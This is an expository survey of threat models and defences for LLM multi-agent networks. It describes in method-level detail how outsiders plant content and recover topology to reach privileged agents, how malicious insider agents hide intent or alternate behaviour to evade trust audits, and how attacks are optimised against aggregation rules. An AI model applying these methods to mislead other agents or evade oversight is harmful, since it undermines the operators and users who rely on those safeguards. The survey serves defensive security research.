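# Threat models for attacking LLM agent networks: white-box, gray-box, black-box and oscillating attackers

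## Agent networks and what a threat model has to state

An agent network is a group of programs that exchange messages to do a task together. Each program, called an agent, uses a large language model (LLM) to read, reason and write. It has a role (such as planner, coder or reviewer), a system prompt that sets out that role, and often a memory and tools. These networks are also called LLM multi-agent systems (LLM-MAS). Developers use them to write software, plan trips and answer hard questions, hoping that several agents will catch mistakes that one would miss. But because agents act on text that other agents wrote, an attacker who controls one agent can mislead the rest.

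Researchers test a proposed defence against an assumed attacker, and a threat model states that attacker's goal, position, knowledge, capabilities and persistence. Without it, a test result is hard to interpret, because a defence may stop every attack from someone who doesn't know it exists but fail against someone who has read its code.

Researchers usually describe an agent network as a graph. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) writes it as G = (V, E), where V is the set of agents and each edge in E lets one agent send messages to another. This graph, called the topology, may be a chain, a star with one agent at the hub, a tree, or a complete graph in which every agent can message every other. In each round, an agent reads the question and its neighbours' latest responses, then writes a new response. After several rounds, the network gives one final answer.

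The network has to turn many responses into that one answer, which it can do with a vote or a manager agent. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) describes a design in which the manager splits the task into subtasks, hands each subtask to a group of agents with the same role, and applies an aggregation rule to their responses. The rule might be an LLM that summarises all the responses, or a formula that picks one.

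### Three families of defence

Detectors look for agents whose messages do not fit in. *G-Safeguard* (2025) combines the agents' past outputs and the topology into one graph, runs a graph neural network over it (a model that evaluates each node using its own features and those of its neighbours), and cuts edges to contain the agents it flags. It has to be trained on examples with labelled malicious agents, which are scarce in practice. Miao and colleagues avoid this requirement by training only on normal conversations. They create artificial anomalies by adding noise to the numerical representations of normal messages, and score each agent by how little it resembles the rest of the network. *SAIGuard* (2026), a later detector, uses both as baselines. All of these methods depend on a malicious agent's text looking different from honest text, so they have little to detect while the agent is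 behaving honestly.

Trust scores carry information about agents from one task to the next. *DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses an audit that labels messages between agents safe or unsafe, and each label changes the sender's score. Doubtful messages go to a jury of other agents, whose votes count in proportion to their trust and stated confidence. When an agent's score falls below an isolation threshold, the system cuts it off and replaces it with a fresh copy that has a clean memory. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) instead uses weights for how much each neighbour influences an agent's opinion, and the defence lowers the weights of suspected adversaries.

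Robust combining rules aim for an acceptable answer even if some inputs are bad, without trying to identify who sent them. The idea comes from distributed computing, where a participant that may behave arbitrarily is called Byzantine. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) traces the best-known rules (Krum, the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean) to distributed machine learning, where the inputs are gradients, the numerical updates that adjust a model. These rules suit text from agents less well, because an honest specialist can be the outlier precisely when it has seen evidence that the others have not. Wang and colleagues' rule converts responses into vectors and selects the one closest in meaning to a sufficiently large subset of the others. It assumes that most agents in the group are honest. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) takes the geometric median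 of scores from several evaluator agents, which remains reliable as long as most evaluators are honest.

### The axes of a threat model

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes an attacker by position, knowledge, goal and persistence. The attacker may be outside the system, inside it as a user with limited rights, or upstream as a supplier of models or tools. Their knowledge is black-box, gray-box or white-box. Their goal is to extract private data, alter what the agents do, or disrupt the service. The attack may be a single interaction or a campaign over many sessions.

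The position axis needs some changes for a network. Chu lists "peer agent" among the actors who may turn out to be untrustworthy, but none of the three positions quite describes one. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works, uses four positions that fit better: an outsider who controls web pages or services that the agents read, a user, a member who controls one or more of the agents, and someone who controls shared infrastructure such as the message router. A malicious agent in this sense is a member, or insider.

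A threat model also needs to describe the attacker's goal in more detail than Chu's axis does. Wang and colleagues distinguish untargeted attacks, which succeed if the final answer is wrong, from targeted attacks, which succeed only if the final answer is the one the attacker chose. The untargeted goal is easier to reach, so success rates for the two are not comparable.

A threat model also has to state the attacker's capability, meaning what it can change as opposed to what it can see. In Abedini and colleagues' threat model, the insider can make its own agents as persuasive and stubborn as it likes, but it can't add or cut edges, rewrite another agent's instructions, or send messages out of turn. Its agents also run on models no stronger than those of the other agents.

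Small differences in an attacker's capabilities can decide a result. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested CP-WBFT, an earlier combining rule that relies on the confidence each agent reports in its own answer. Their network had seven agents: four honest ones on a strong model, two honest ones on a weaker model, and one adversary that always reported a confidence of 1.0. When every agent was connected to every other, the strong agents answered 85% of commonsense questions correctly before exchanging messages and 17% afterwards. Under Lee and colleagues' own method, in which each agent scores its neighbours' answers and discards the lowest, the strong agents went from 83% to 82%. The commonsense set had only 30 questions, but the results on 100 mathematics problems also favoured their method, with accuracy falling from 81% to 50% under CP-WBFT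 and from 81% to 78% under theirs. A test that required the adversary to report its confidence honestly would have missed this weakness in CP-WBFT.

A threat model also has to state how many agents the attacker controls and whether they coordinate. Guarantees usually hold only up to some limit, which takes different forms. Lee and colleagues assume that no reliable agent has more than F Byzantine neighbours, which is a condition on the graph as well as on the number of Byzantine agents. Yang and colleagues point out that where agents can join freely or create new agents during a run, a fraction such as "one in five is malicious" is undefined until the system defines who counts as a member.

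### Black-box, gray-box and white-box

The three knowledge settings come from research on single models, where they are fairly clear. In Chu's version, a black-box attacker observes only inputs and outputs, a gray-box attacker knows the architecture but not the weights (the numbers set during training), and a white-box attacker has full access.

*Comprehensive Vulnerability Analysis is Necessary for Trustworthy LLM-MAS* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) restates the settings for networks. Its black-box attacker acts like a regular user and knows nothing about the system, while its white-box attacker has access to everything in it. The paper gives two very different gray-box cases. In the first, the attacker infers the topology from what the network does, as one might guess the workflow of a simulated software company. In the second, the attacker knows the models and inputs of a few particular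 agents and nothing about the rest. A paper could report either attacker as "gray-box", even though a defence that hides the topology would hinder only the first.

The label "white-box" is ambiguous for a network, because an attacker can have full access to some parts and not others. Wang and colleagues give their attacker white-box access to the malicious agents, meaning their models, prompts and assigned subtasks. The attacker may or may not also know each of three other things: the honest agents' responses, the aggregation rule and the manager's model. This gives eight possible attackers, all with white-box access to the malicious agents. The black-box attacker in *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (Liang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) is an outsider who submits queries and sees only the final output. An insider always sees more than that, because its agent receives messages from its neighbours in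 every round.

Other papers use these terms differently. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) defines access relative to one target model, and its black-box setting includes the logits, the model's numerical scores for each possible next word, which an ordinary user doesn't see. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, put insider threats under white-box and compromised insiders with limited authority under gray-box. Both placements are defensible, but they show that "insider" describes an attacker's position and very little about its knowledge.

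### A panel of five agents

In a small example, a panel of five agents answers a long series of yes-or-no questions. For each question, every agent sends its answer and reasons to the other four, reads theirs, and then votes. Agents 1 to 4 are honest but make mistakes, and agent 5 is malicious. An audit labels each message safe or unsafe, and these labels contribute to a trust score between 0 and 1 for each agent. Each vote counts in proportion to the voter's score, and an agent whose score drops below 0.3 leaves the panel.

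The scoring follows Li and colleagues, who keep two running totals for each agent, α for good evidence and β for bad, and compute

trust = α / (α + β).

A safe label adds an amount ω to α. An unsafe label adds ω × Ψ to β, where the penalty factor Ψ is much larger than 1, so an agent loses trust quickly and earns it back slowly. Their system weights the jury's votes on whether a message is harmful. The example simplifies this by having the panel weight votes on the answer itself.

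Suppose all five agents have a score of 0.9. Agent 5 then holds 20% of the vote, and its vote settles the outcome only when the honest agents split two against two. If the audit lowers its score to 0.4, its share falls to 10% (0.4 out of 4.0), but it still breaks an even split. Its messages also reach the other agents before they vote, so its influence is larger than its share.

The table shows what each setting usually reveals to an attacker who controls agent 5.

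| Part of the panel | Black-box | Gray-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 5 itself (model, prompt, memory) | yes | yes | yes |
| Other agents' messages | those sent to agent 5 | those sent to agent 5, sometimes more | all |
| Topology | no, beyond agent 5's own neighbours | often, by inference | yes |
| Other agents' models and prompts | no | for some agents | yes |
| Combining rule | no | sometimes | yes |
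| Audit | no | perhaps its general type | yes, in full |
| Trust scores and thresholds | no | perhaps a rough estimate | yes, with current values |

The gray-box column is the least settled. He and colleagues describe two gray-box cases without mentioning the audit or the trust scores, so the column's entries in those rows are a convention that a particular paper may not follow. The panel is also a complete graph, so agent 5 receives every message anyway and the second row hardly separates the settings. That row would separate them much more if the agents were connected in a chain.

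In the table, white-box access means read access, so a white-box attacker can see agent 5's trust score and plan around it. Editing the score requires a further capability, and an attacker who has it has probably moved from the member position to the infrastructure position.

Published threat models often leave some of these rows blank. Li and colleagues describe an attacker that behaves normally, builds up trust and turns malicious when certain queries appear, but they do not state in their threat model whether it knows the penalty factor or the threshold. Their success rates are therefore hard to apply to an attacker that knows these values.

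### Two meanings of "adaptive", and conduct over time

Many papers claim that a defence withstands "adaptive" attacks, but *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the word has two meanings. Machine-learning papers use it for an attacker who knows the defence and designs the attack against it, which *PIPETTE* calls "defense-adaptive" (more plainly, defence-aware). The security community uses it for an attacker who interacts with the target repeatedly and refines the attack each time, which *PIPETTE* calls "iterative-adaptive" (or just iterative).

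An attacker can be iterative without being defence-aware, or defence-aware without being iterative. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) defines adaptive attacks purely by knowledge of the defence. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for single agents, also calls its attacker adaptive, but that attacker does not know which defence the agent runs, if any. It knows only the broad categories of defence from public literature and improves the attack by watching outcomes, so it is iterative but not defence-aware. Someone who reads the panel's published combining rule, writes one message with that rule in mind and never revises it is defence-aware but not iterative. In the version Wang and colleagues aim at their own rule, the attacker is both, since it knows the rule and improves candidate responses on a private copy of the network. Because the trial and error happens on the copy, a limit on queries to the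 real network would not stop it.

An oscillating attacker's agent alternates between honest and malicious behaviour, a pattern known in older work on trust as an on-off attack. A sleeper agent is similar, but it stays honest until a trigger or a chosen time. Neither Chu's axes nor the three settings in the 2025 paper by He and colleagues include oscillation. Persistence comes closest, but a persistent attacker can attack on every question without ever alternating.

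Papers sometimes also call this behavior "adaptive". *To trust or not to trust* (2025), which keeps trust records for messages and for agents, discusses two attacks by someone who knows about the trust mechanism. In the first, the attacker words malicious messages so that they pass the check. The paper considers this unrealistic because it would require feedback from scores that outsiders can't access. In the second, the agent behaves well at first and attacks later. This requires no access to the scores, or even knowledge that they exist. With only the information in the black-box column of the table, Agent 5 could toss a coin before each question and give a wrong answer on heads. With the white-box column, it could work out after each audit whether its score would survive another unsafe label, and wait if not.

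## Testing against attackers with limited knowledge: the black-box and gray-box settings

The white-box attacker in the panel example can read every prompt, message and trust score. The panel's operator could reasonably doubt that a real attacker would have this access. An outsider has the public interface and perhaps a few web pages that the agents will read. A company that supplies one agent sees the messages that reach that agent. Neither has the audit's code. An operator who rejects a defence because it fails against an attacker with that code may end up with no defence, and do worse against the attackers the panel actually faces.

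Liang and colleagues make this case for agent networks. In their view, some earlier studies cover only attacks with small goals, such as getting an agent to reveal its prompt. Others cover attacks that do serious damage, but only if the attacker can impersonate agents, hijack messages or read memory, which the paper calls "seldom feasible in practical settings". The agents most worth attacking, those that run commands or change files, rarely deal with outsiders directly and usually check the identity of whoever contacts them.

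*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey of attacks on LLM-directed robots, ranks the settings in much the same way. It calls white-box attacks the best for finding worst-case weaknesses but the least practical. It considers black-box attacks the most practical and common, but often weaker because they depend on trial and error. It describes gray-box attacks, in which the attacker has learned something about the system from public interfaces or reverse engineering, as a realistic and dangerous middle ground.

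Survey evidence on whether research assumptions match practice is mixed. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) asked 271 AI practitioners about matters such as who could access their systems and where their data came from. It found some mismatches, such as datasets often having fewer features in practice than in research, but it also found that all six of the attack settings it studied apply in practice. These results are a reason to check threat models against real systems, but not to dismiss strong attackers as unrealistic. The survey asked how people use AI, not who attacks it. It is plausible that most real attackers know little, but none of these works measures this.

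### What an outsider can do with inputs and outputs

A black-box attacker can send queries and compare the answers as often as the interface allows. In many systems, the attacker can also put text where the agents will read it, such as on a web page or in a shared document. Most black-box threat models for agents allow this because anything an agent reads is an input.

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) consider a network in which only one agent talks to the user and reads outside sources. The others work from what this interface agent passes on. The attacker doesn't know the models' weights or how the system retrieves documents, but can add text to its knowledge base. Of the 18 models tested, 17 carried out a malicious command when it came from the user's prompt, 15 when it came from a poisoned document, and all 18 when it came from another agent. The difference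 rests on few models, since only one resisted the prompt and three the document. Still, the agents behind the interface agent may be more likely to carry out a malicious request if it passes one on.

Liang and colleagues tested two existing attacks that succeeded up to 77% of the time on single agents but never produced a harmful action, such as deleting a file, on three multi-agent frameworks. In the case they examined, the agent that read the malicious content could not delete files, and nothing passed the instruction to the agent that could. Their own attack, TOMA, tries to solve this by first working out the network's topology, then using it to choose a path to an agent with the necessary privileges.

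The attacker in this study starts with no knowledge of the topology, the agents' configurations or how they communicate. It can't read messages between agents, see their memory or impersonate them. It can only use the public interface and plant content in web pages or documents that the network's outermost agents read.

To measure how well the attacker recovered the topology, Liang and colleagues used the F1 score, which penalises both missing items and invented ones:

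F1 = 2 × (correct items) / (true items + guessed items).

If an outsider listed five agents for the five-agent panel, four of them real and one invented, the score would be 2 × 4 / (5 + 5) = 0.8. The paper computes one score for the agents and another for the links between them, then takes their harmonic mean. Across three frameworks and five topologies, all using GPT-4o, the combined score averaged 0.941. The lowest score was 0.897, for a star, and one chain had a perfect score.

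The full attack targeted an agent that could run commands and took no instructions from users. Liang and colleagues ran it 50 times in each of 180 configurations, and it succeeded in 40% to 78% of runs, depending on the topology, framework, model and goal. Getting the agent to do something harmless but irrelevant was generally easier than getting it to do damage. The choice of model mattered most. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most vulnerable and GPT-4o the least. Both models are now old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about a network built today.

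The study also reports an 85% success rate on two real applications, a research assistant with 8 agents and a trading system with 12. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 40% to 78% because it counts scenarios, 17 of 20, in which the attacker had up to ten rounds to revise the attack and needed only one to succeed. An attack that worked in just 20% of independent attempts would succeed at least once in ten tries about 89% of the time. The successful attacks took four rounds on average, so a limit on repeated attempts might have lowered the figure considerably.

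In two of the three failures, the planted content ended up in saved files that no agent read again during the run. In the third, the agents took in mostly numerical data, which left little room for a written instruction.

### T-Guard

Liang and colleagues also built a prototype defence, T-Guard. It checks whether the output of an outermost agent matches what that agent saw, and uses the result to update trust scores across the topology. Agents with low scores can no longer take risky actions, such as changing important files or contacting other agents. Unlike the panel, T-Guard can restrict what an agent does while leaving it in place.

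T-Guard's headline figure of 94.8% of attacks blocked includes attacks that would have failed anyway, because it is 100% minus the 5.2% that succeeded. Without T-Guard, about 48% succeeded, so the defence stopped roughly nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. It did best in the mesh, where 2.6% of attacks got through, and worst in the ring, where 8.2% did. The overhead was modest, at about 8% of throughput and 31 milliseconds of delay under normal load.

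These tests used one framework, Magentic-One, and one model, GPT-4o. The paper says that T-Guard counteracts "complex adaptive threats", but its evaluation does not describe an attacker who knows about the defence. T-Guard could be useful to an operator who expects nobody to study it, but these results are much weaker evidence for an operator who plans to publish its code.

### When a hidden topology leaks

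Liang and colleagues tested how much knowing the network's topology helped their attacker. They withheld the recovered topology, so the attacker had to spread the malicious content without direction. On Magentic-One with GPT-4o, success at causing harm fell from 46% to 6% in a tree and from 42% to 4% in a chain. Most of the attack's success therefore depended on the topology, which operators may rely on keeping secret but which the attacker had recovered through the public interface.

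An attacker that starts in the black-box column of the panel's table may not stay there. Once it has recovered the topology, it fits one of the two gray-box cases that He and colleagues describe, even though nobody leaked anything. But it does not gain all the knowledge listed in the gray-box column. The F1 scores measure only how well it recovers the agents' identities and links, not whether it could also learn the combining rule, the audit or anyone's trust score.

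How easily a topology leaks depends on the system. Liang and colleagues relied on the agents' readiness to describe themselves and the agents they work with. *WebWeaver* (2026) points out that keyword filters can easily stop methods that ask agents to identify themselves. Its own method instead infers the topology from the content of ordinary conversations, but its attacker controls one of the agents. A keyword filter might therefore stop the outsider in *Don't Trust Your Upstream* but not the insider in *WebWeaver*.

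Other researchers are trying to make the topology harder to discover. *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection* (2026) presents a false structure to an attacker who has only queries and responses. *Illusion* (2026) tries to disguise the topology while preserving the network's behaviour. It describes its attacker as black-box, with access only to the final output, but also gives the attacker an ordered sequence of the messages between agents, which an ordinary user wouldn't have. It is good for the operator if a defence works against this stronger attacker, but the black-box label doesn't accurately describe what the paper tested.

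### What gray-box papers grant

The gray-box label has the same problem to a greater degree, because partial knowledge of a system can take many forms. Three studies from 2025 show how much gray-box attackers can differ.

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 300 attack cases on agent networks across education, law, finance, healthcare and news, with a team of four agents in each field. The attacker knows every agent's role and tools, but not the models' parameters, architecture or safety training. This is partial knowledge in the ordinary sense, but it isn't gray-box by Chu's definition, which requires knowledge of the architecture, and it doesn't match either of He and colleagues' two cases.

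What the attacker can do varies much more than what it knows. Depending on the case, it may alter the user's request, plant text in something the agents read, add malicious tools, or rewrite the system prompts of one or more agents. Kavathekar and colleagues tested ten models in several arrangements. In the three arrangements built with the AutoGen framework, averaging over the models gives these results:

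- A false claim of authority in the user's request succeeded in 78% to 82% of cases.
- Malicious text in tools or outside sources succeeded in 27% to 56%.
- A single agent that gave wrong or disruptive output succeeded in 44% to 47%.
- Agents that colluded succeeded in 3% to 13%.

Controlling several agents surprisingly helped less than rewording a request, partly because of the scoring. In several collusion cases, one agent completed its part of the malicious task but the other failed, which lowered the overall score. The rates are therefore a poor way to rank the attacks. But they show that success can range from 3% to 82% while the attacker's knowledge stays the same, so a paper that reports only the knowledge setting omits much of what determines its result.

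The benchmark also includes 100 harmless tasks, which help show whether a defence leaves the network usable. When agents took turns in a fixed order, the team running Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had the best safety score of the ten, at 54 out of 100, but completed only 17% of the harmless tasks. If the benchmark had included only attacks, this team would have ranked first despite being barely usable.

The attacker in *Agents Under Siege* (Khan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) has a different kind of partial knowledge. Each link in the network can carry only a limited amount of text, messages may arrive out of order, and some links have safety filters. The attacker starts at one agent and tries to make another agent, which outsiders can't reach directly, produce harmful text. It knows the architecture of the target's model, part of the network's topology, and the limits on the links. It also knows that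 some links have filters, and it can estimate the risk of detection.

On JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the attack succeeded on average 72.6% of the time against Llama-2-7B, 81.2% against Mistral-7B and 46.2% against the newer Llama-3.1-8B. An established attack designed for single models succeeded 1.7%, 32.4% and 0% of the time, respectively. The paper's introduction gives success rates of up to 94%, but the highest figure in its main results table is 84%.

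This attacker is closer to white-box than it first appears. Khan and colleagues say that it has no direct access to the model's parameters, but their method uses gradients, and computing those requires the weights of some model. All the models they tested have publicly available weights, so anyone who knows which one a target runs can download a full copy. For such targets, knowing the architecture differs little in practice from knowing the weights. Guessing the wrong model may lower the success rate only slightly. Attacks developed on Llama-2-7B succeeded 74% of the time against that model, 71% against Mistral-7B and 68% against Gemma-2-9B.

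Knowledge of the topology is a more serious assumption, and Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't cover networks whose topology is unknown or changes. Their attack did best in a complete graph, at about 78%, and worst in a chain, at about 60%, whereas Liang and colleagues' attack did relatively badly in both chains and densely connected meshes. Liang and colleagues' explanation for the mesh result is that other agents have more chances to reword or filter the malicious content. Khan and colleagues' attacker, however, benefits from having several routes. An operator who added links to resist Liang and colleagues' attack might therefore make Khan and colleagues' attack more effective.

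*Who's the Mole?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) puts a single malicious agent inside the network. The agent keeps to its assigned role, writes fluently and hides its intent. It may argue for a second-best solution, shift the discussion to a slightly different question, present false information as accepted fact, or waste time with unnecessary detail. The paper calls this setting black-box because no agent can see the others' system prompts or role assignments. But this insider has far more access than Liang and colleagues' black-box outsider.

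The tests covered six datasets and three ways of organising the agents, with 100 questions for each combination. Accuracy fell most when the agents discussed a problem as equals and voted. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it fell from 84% to 55% when the malicious agent introduced false information, and to 51% when it shifted the question. Wasting time hardly changed accuracy, but on one set of general-knowledge questions it increased the text the agents processed by 68%. Measuring only accuracy would miss the resulting increase in computing costs.

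Xie and colleagues also built a detector, which estimates each agent's personality traits from its behaviour, watches for changes and asks follow-up questions. Its F1 score for identifying malicious agents was between 65 and 81 out of 100 for agents that hid their intent, and above 89 for openly malicious ones in the centralised arrangement. The time-wasting agent was the hardest to catch. Removing a detected agent raised accuracy on knowledge and arithmetic questions, sometimes by about 10 percentage points, but lowered it on HumanEval, perhaps because the remaining agents had less help.

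None of these malicious agents oscillates. The agent in *Who's the Mole?* is subtle only because each of its messages looks reasonable. The table compares the four attackers.

| Study | Position | What the attacker knows | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Outsider | Nothing at first; infers the agents and topology | The target agent carries out the planted instruction |
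| Kavathekar and colleagues | Varies by attack, from outsider to member | Every agent's role and tools | A malicious action, or in some cases a derailed task |
| Khan and colleagues | Inside, starting at one agent | Part of the topology, link limits, the risk from filters, the target's architecture | The target agent produces harmful text |
| Xie and colleagues | Member | The conversation, but not other agents' prompts or assigned roles | Lower accuracy or higher cost, without looking malicious |

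Abedini and colleagues describe another combination, an insider that knows the protocol but not the topology. A detector for odd messages might catch a crude insider but have no effect on an attacker who enters through a web page. Two papers could each report that a defence stops 90% of gray-box attacks, yet they may not have tested any of the same attackers.

### Which secrets can an operator keep?

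Researchers may choose a limited attacker because it suits their defence. If a filter works only while nobody knows how it works, assuming an ignorant attacker guarantees a good result. The network's topology gives some reason for this suspicion, since it seemed safe to assume it was secret until Liang and colleagues recovered it from outside. Their own test of T-Guard can be criticised on the same grounds. Researchers who assume that an attacker lacks some piece of information should at least explain why the attacker couldn't obtain it.

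*Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) proposes four layers of protection for agents, one of which uses an LLM as a judge to approve or block each tool call. Ge assumes a black-box, non-adaptive attacker who can plant malicious instructions, poison a knowledge base or publish a malicious plugin, but knows nothing about the judge. Attackers who repeatedly refine their inputs against a known judge are explicitly out of scope. Against the in-scope attacker, five LLM judges stopped 93.0% to 98.5% of malicious calls from planted instructions and poisoned knowledge. Malicious plugins were harder to stop. The judges that kept a reasonable balance between missed attacks and false alarms stopped 75% to 94% of them.

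Stating the exclusion makes clear where the numbers apply, though it doesn't strengthen the defence. It also lets readers examine whether the judge would stay secret. The judges were widely available models, so an attacker could try its inputs against several likely candidates. Khan and colleagues' transfer results suggest that this might work, although they attacked agents rather than judges.

Ge also considers how common attacks are, which threat models often omit. If only 1% of tool calls were malicious, just 22.7% of the calls blocked by the best judge running on local hardware would be attacks, and the rest would be false alarms. T-Guard's checks on the outermost agents wrongly flagged 2.5% to 4.9% of harmless inputs, in a test where half of all inputs were attacks. Anyone who defends a limited attacker as more realistic should also want a realistic attack rate, and at such a rate these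 defences look less usable than their detection rates imply.

The best reply to the charge of convenience is that some secrets are easier to keep than others. Wang and colleagues note that a developer may publish the aggregation rule to earn users' trust but keep the manager's model private. A topology often stays the same from one query to the next, so an outsider can keep probing until the answers agree. A trust score is easier to hide because it can change after every audit and stay on the operator's server, and no agent needs to see it to do its work.

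An attacker may learn little about its own score from the panel's answers. Suppose the four honest agents each have a score of 0.9, and agent 5 tries to work out its score by watching which answers win. When the honest agents split two against two, agent 5's side wins whether its score is 0.4 or 0.9. When they split three against one, the three have a combined score of 2.7, which agent 5 can't overturn with any score up to 1. Agent 5 therefore learns nothing about its score from the final answers until the score falls below 0.3 and the panel removes the agent. If the honest agents had unequal scores, agent 5 could learn a little from some close votes. An attacker who could enter one agent after another might also learn something about the threshold from the ones the panel removed.

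An attacker could work out its own agent's trust score without seeing it, because the score depends on the agent's past conduct, which the attacker knows. It would need to run a copy of the audit on its own messages and know the starting totals, the amount that each safe label adds and the penalty for an unsafe one. Keeping the scores on a private server therefore protects them only while the attacker can't reproduce the audit or doesn't know these numbers.

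## Testing against attackers who know everything: the white-box setting

The panel's trust scores stay hidden only as long as its audit stays hidden, and cryptographers have long distrusted this kind of secrecy. Kerckhoffs's principle, which Auguste Kerckhoffs set out for military ciphers in 1883, is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The reason is that an operator can quickly replace a leaked key, but has to create a new design if the old one leaks.

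It isn't obvious what the key would be in an agent network, but a fresh random choice for each question, such as which messages to audit, would qualify, because an attacker who had read all the code still couldn't predict it. The combining rule, the audit and the isolation threshold are all part of the design, and agent 5's trust score follows from the design and agent 5's own conduct, so none of these is a key. The panel makes no such random choice, so under Kerckhoffs's principle its defence should work even when the attacker knows everything about it.

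Testing against a fully informed attacker also removes the need to test against many others, because an attacker who knows more can always ignore the extra knowledge. A defence that stops the best possible white-box attack therefore stops the best attack from anyone who knows less, provided that both attackers can change the same things. Wang and colleagues use this reasoning to justify letting their attacker read the honest agents' responses. They concede that this access has limited applicability in practice, but it gives them an upper bound on the threat. However, the argument applies to the best possible attack, and researchers can only run the attacks they think of, so a defence that stops one white-box attack may still fail against a better one.

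Machine-learning defences have often failed against attackers who knew how they worked. In the 2010s, researchers proposed many ways to protect image classifiers from manipulated inputs, and others broke many of them by designing attacks around each one. The same has since happened to defences for language models. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) cites *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which attackers who knew the defence got past all 12 systems tested, more than 90% of the time for most of them.

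### What each piece of knowledge was worth

Wang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about agent networks, because they withhold one piece of knowledge from the attacker at a time. They built networks for education, finance, healthcare, law and news, and gave each 100 tasks. In each network, a manager hands subtasks to groups of ten agents, which run on a mix of six models. Two of the ten agents in one group are malicious and can coordinate their responses.

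The attack, called ReMA, drafts malicious responses, tries them on a private copy of the network and revises the most promising ones for 15 rounds. With the published settings, it tries 116 sets of responses for each subtask attacked and sends only the final choice to the real network. If the attacker lacks some information, it puts a guess in the copy instead.

The table shows results for one existing defence, the geometric-median rule from *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*. The attack is untargeted, so it succeeds on a task if an LLM judge finds the final answer wrong. Each range covers the five fields.

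| What the attacker lacks | What it uses instead | Tasks with a wrong final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not needed | 90–94% |
| Honest agents' responses | Eight responses from agents of its own | 83–92% |
| Manager's model | Three candidate models | Roughly 75% |
| Combining rule | Candidate rules, switched every three rounds | 47–57% |
| All three | All of these guesses | 47–54% |

Knowing the combining rule helped the attacker by far the most. Without it, the attacker did about as badly as when it also didn't know the manager's model or the honest responses. Access to the honest responses is the hardest to defend as realistic, but it added only about four percentage points when the attacker knew everything else, so removing it would barely change the result of this white-box test.

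Seeing the honest responses mattered more against another rule, which filters out suspicious responses and summarises the rest. An attacker who knew this rule but not the manager's model succeeded on 59% to 75% of tasks without seeing them, and on 79% to 85% after seeing them. This may be because a summary can include something from every response.

Hiding the rule probably helps less than the drop of about 40 points suggests. In another test, the attacker guessed one rule and designed the whole attack for it. In one example from Wang and colleagues, an attack designed for the filter-and-summarise rule succeeded 92% of the time against plain summarisation, compared with 77% for an attack that switched between candidate rules. An attack designed for one version of CP-WBFT, the rule that relies on agents' confidence, succeeded 94% of the time against the other version. If an operator picks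 a combining rule from the published literature, an attacker can find the same short list of rules.

Even the attacker in the bottom row knows a good deal. Its candidate models and rules come from the lists used to build the networks, so its guesses include the true rule. This probably didn't help much, as attacks designed for a single wrong rule still succeeded 49% to 56% of the time against the geometric median. ReMA also implicitly assumes that the attacker knows the correct answer to each subtask, because it scores untargeted drafts by how far they pull the result away from that answer. A capable attacker could often work out the answer, but perhaps not on the hard questions for which people most want several agents.

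The geometric-median rule failed even though all the evaluators were honest and its guarantee requires only an honest majority. The malicious agents wrote responses that the evaluators scored highly, and a median doesn't help when most of the scores are wrong in the same direction. A white-box test can reveal attacks like this one that a guarantee doesn't cover.

### SecMAS

Wang and colleagues' own combining rule, SecMAS, adapts Krum to text. It compares the vectors that represent the responses by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. For a group of m agents, of which the operator assumes at most f are malicious, the score of a response r is

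S(r) = the sum of r's similarities to the m − f − 2 responses closest to it.

The manager uses the response with the highest score. With ten agents and f = 2, each response is scored on its six closest neighbours. At most one of a malicious response's neighbours is also malicious, so at least five come from honest agents. A malicious response can therefore score well only by resembling honest ones, and then it may do little damage.

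Against SecMAS, ReMA succeeded on no more than 2% of tasks in any field, even when the attacker knew the rule and optimised its responses on a copy that used it. When there was no attack, SecMAS's answers were about as close to the reference answers as those from the other rules, though five runs per field could be too few to detect a small difference.

The operator has to choose f. With two malicious agents, SecMAS was vulnerable when f was 1 but held up at values from 2 to 4. When the number of malicious agents is unknown, Wang and colleagues therefore suggest a cautious setting of m/2 − 1, which is 4 in a group of ten.

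They also prove a guarantee. Suppose every honest response has a similarity of more than 1 − ε to the correct answer. Then the response that SecMAS selects has a similarity of more than 1 − C²ε to it, where

C = 1 + 2√((m − f − 2) / (m − 2f − 1)).

The proof has two cases. If the selected response is honest, it is close to the correct answer by assumption. If it is malicious, it must have scored at least as well as the honest ones, which is possible only if it is close to some honest response. That honest response is in turn close to the correct answer. The guarantee holds with probability greater than 1 − m exp(−ε²/2σ²), where σ describes how widely honest responses scatter.

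The guarantee is much weaker than the experimental results. For m = 10 and f = 2, C² is about 10.2, so guaranteeing a similarity of 0.5 would require every honest response to have a similarity above 0.95. With the cautious setting of f = 4, C² rises to 25 and the required similarity to 0.98. The experiments suggest that honest agents are not this close. Without an attack, the networks' final answers had a utility score of about 0.89, which corresponds to a similarity of 0.78. If honest responses to subtasks were equally close, ε would be 0.22 and the theorem would guarantee only a similarity above −1.24, which is always true because a cosine can't be lower than −1. The low success rates against SecMAS are good experimental evidence, but the theorem doesn't seem to explain them.

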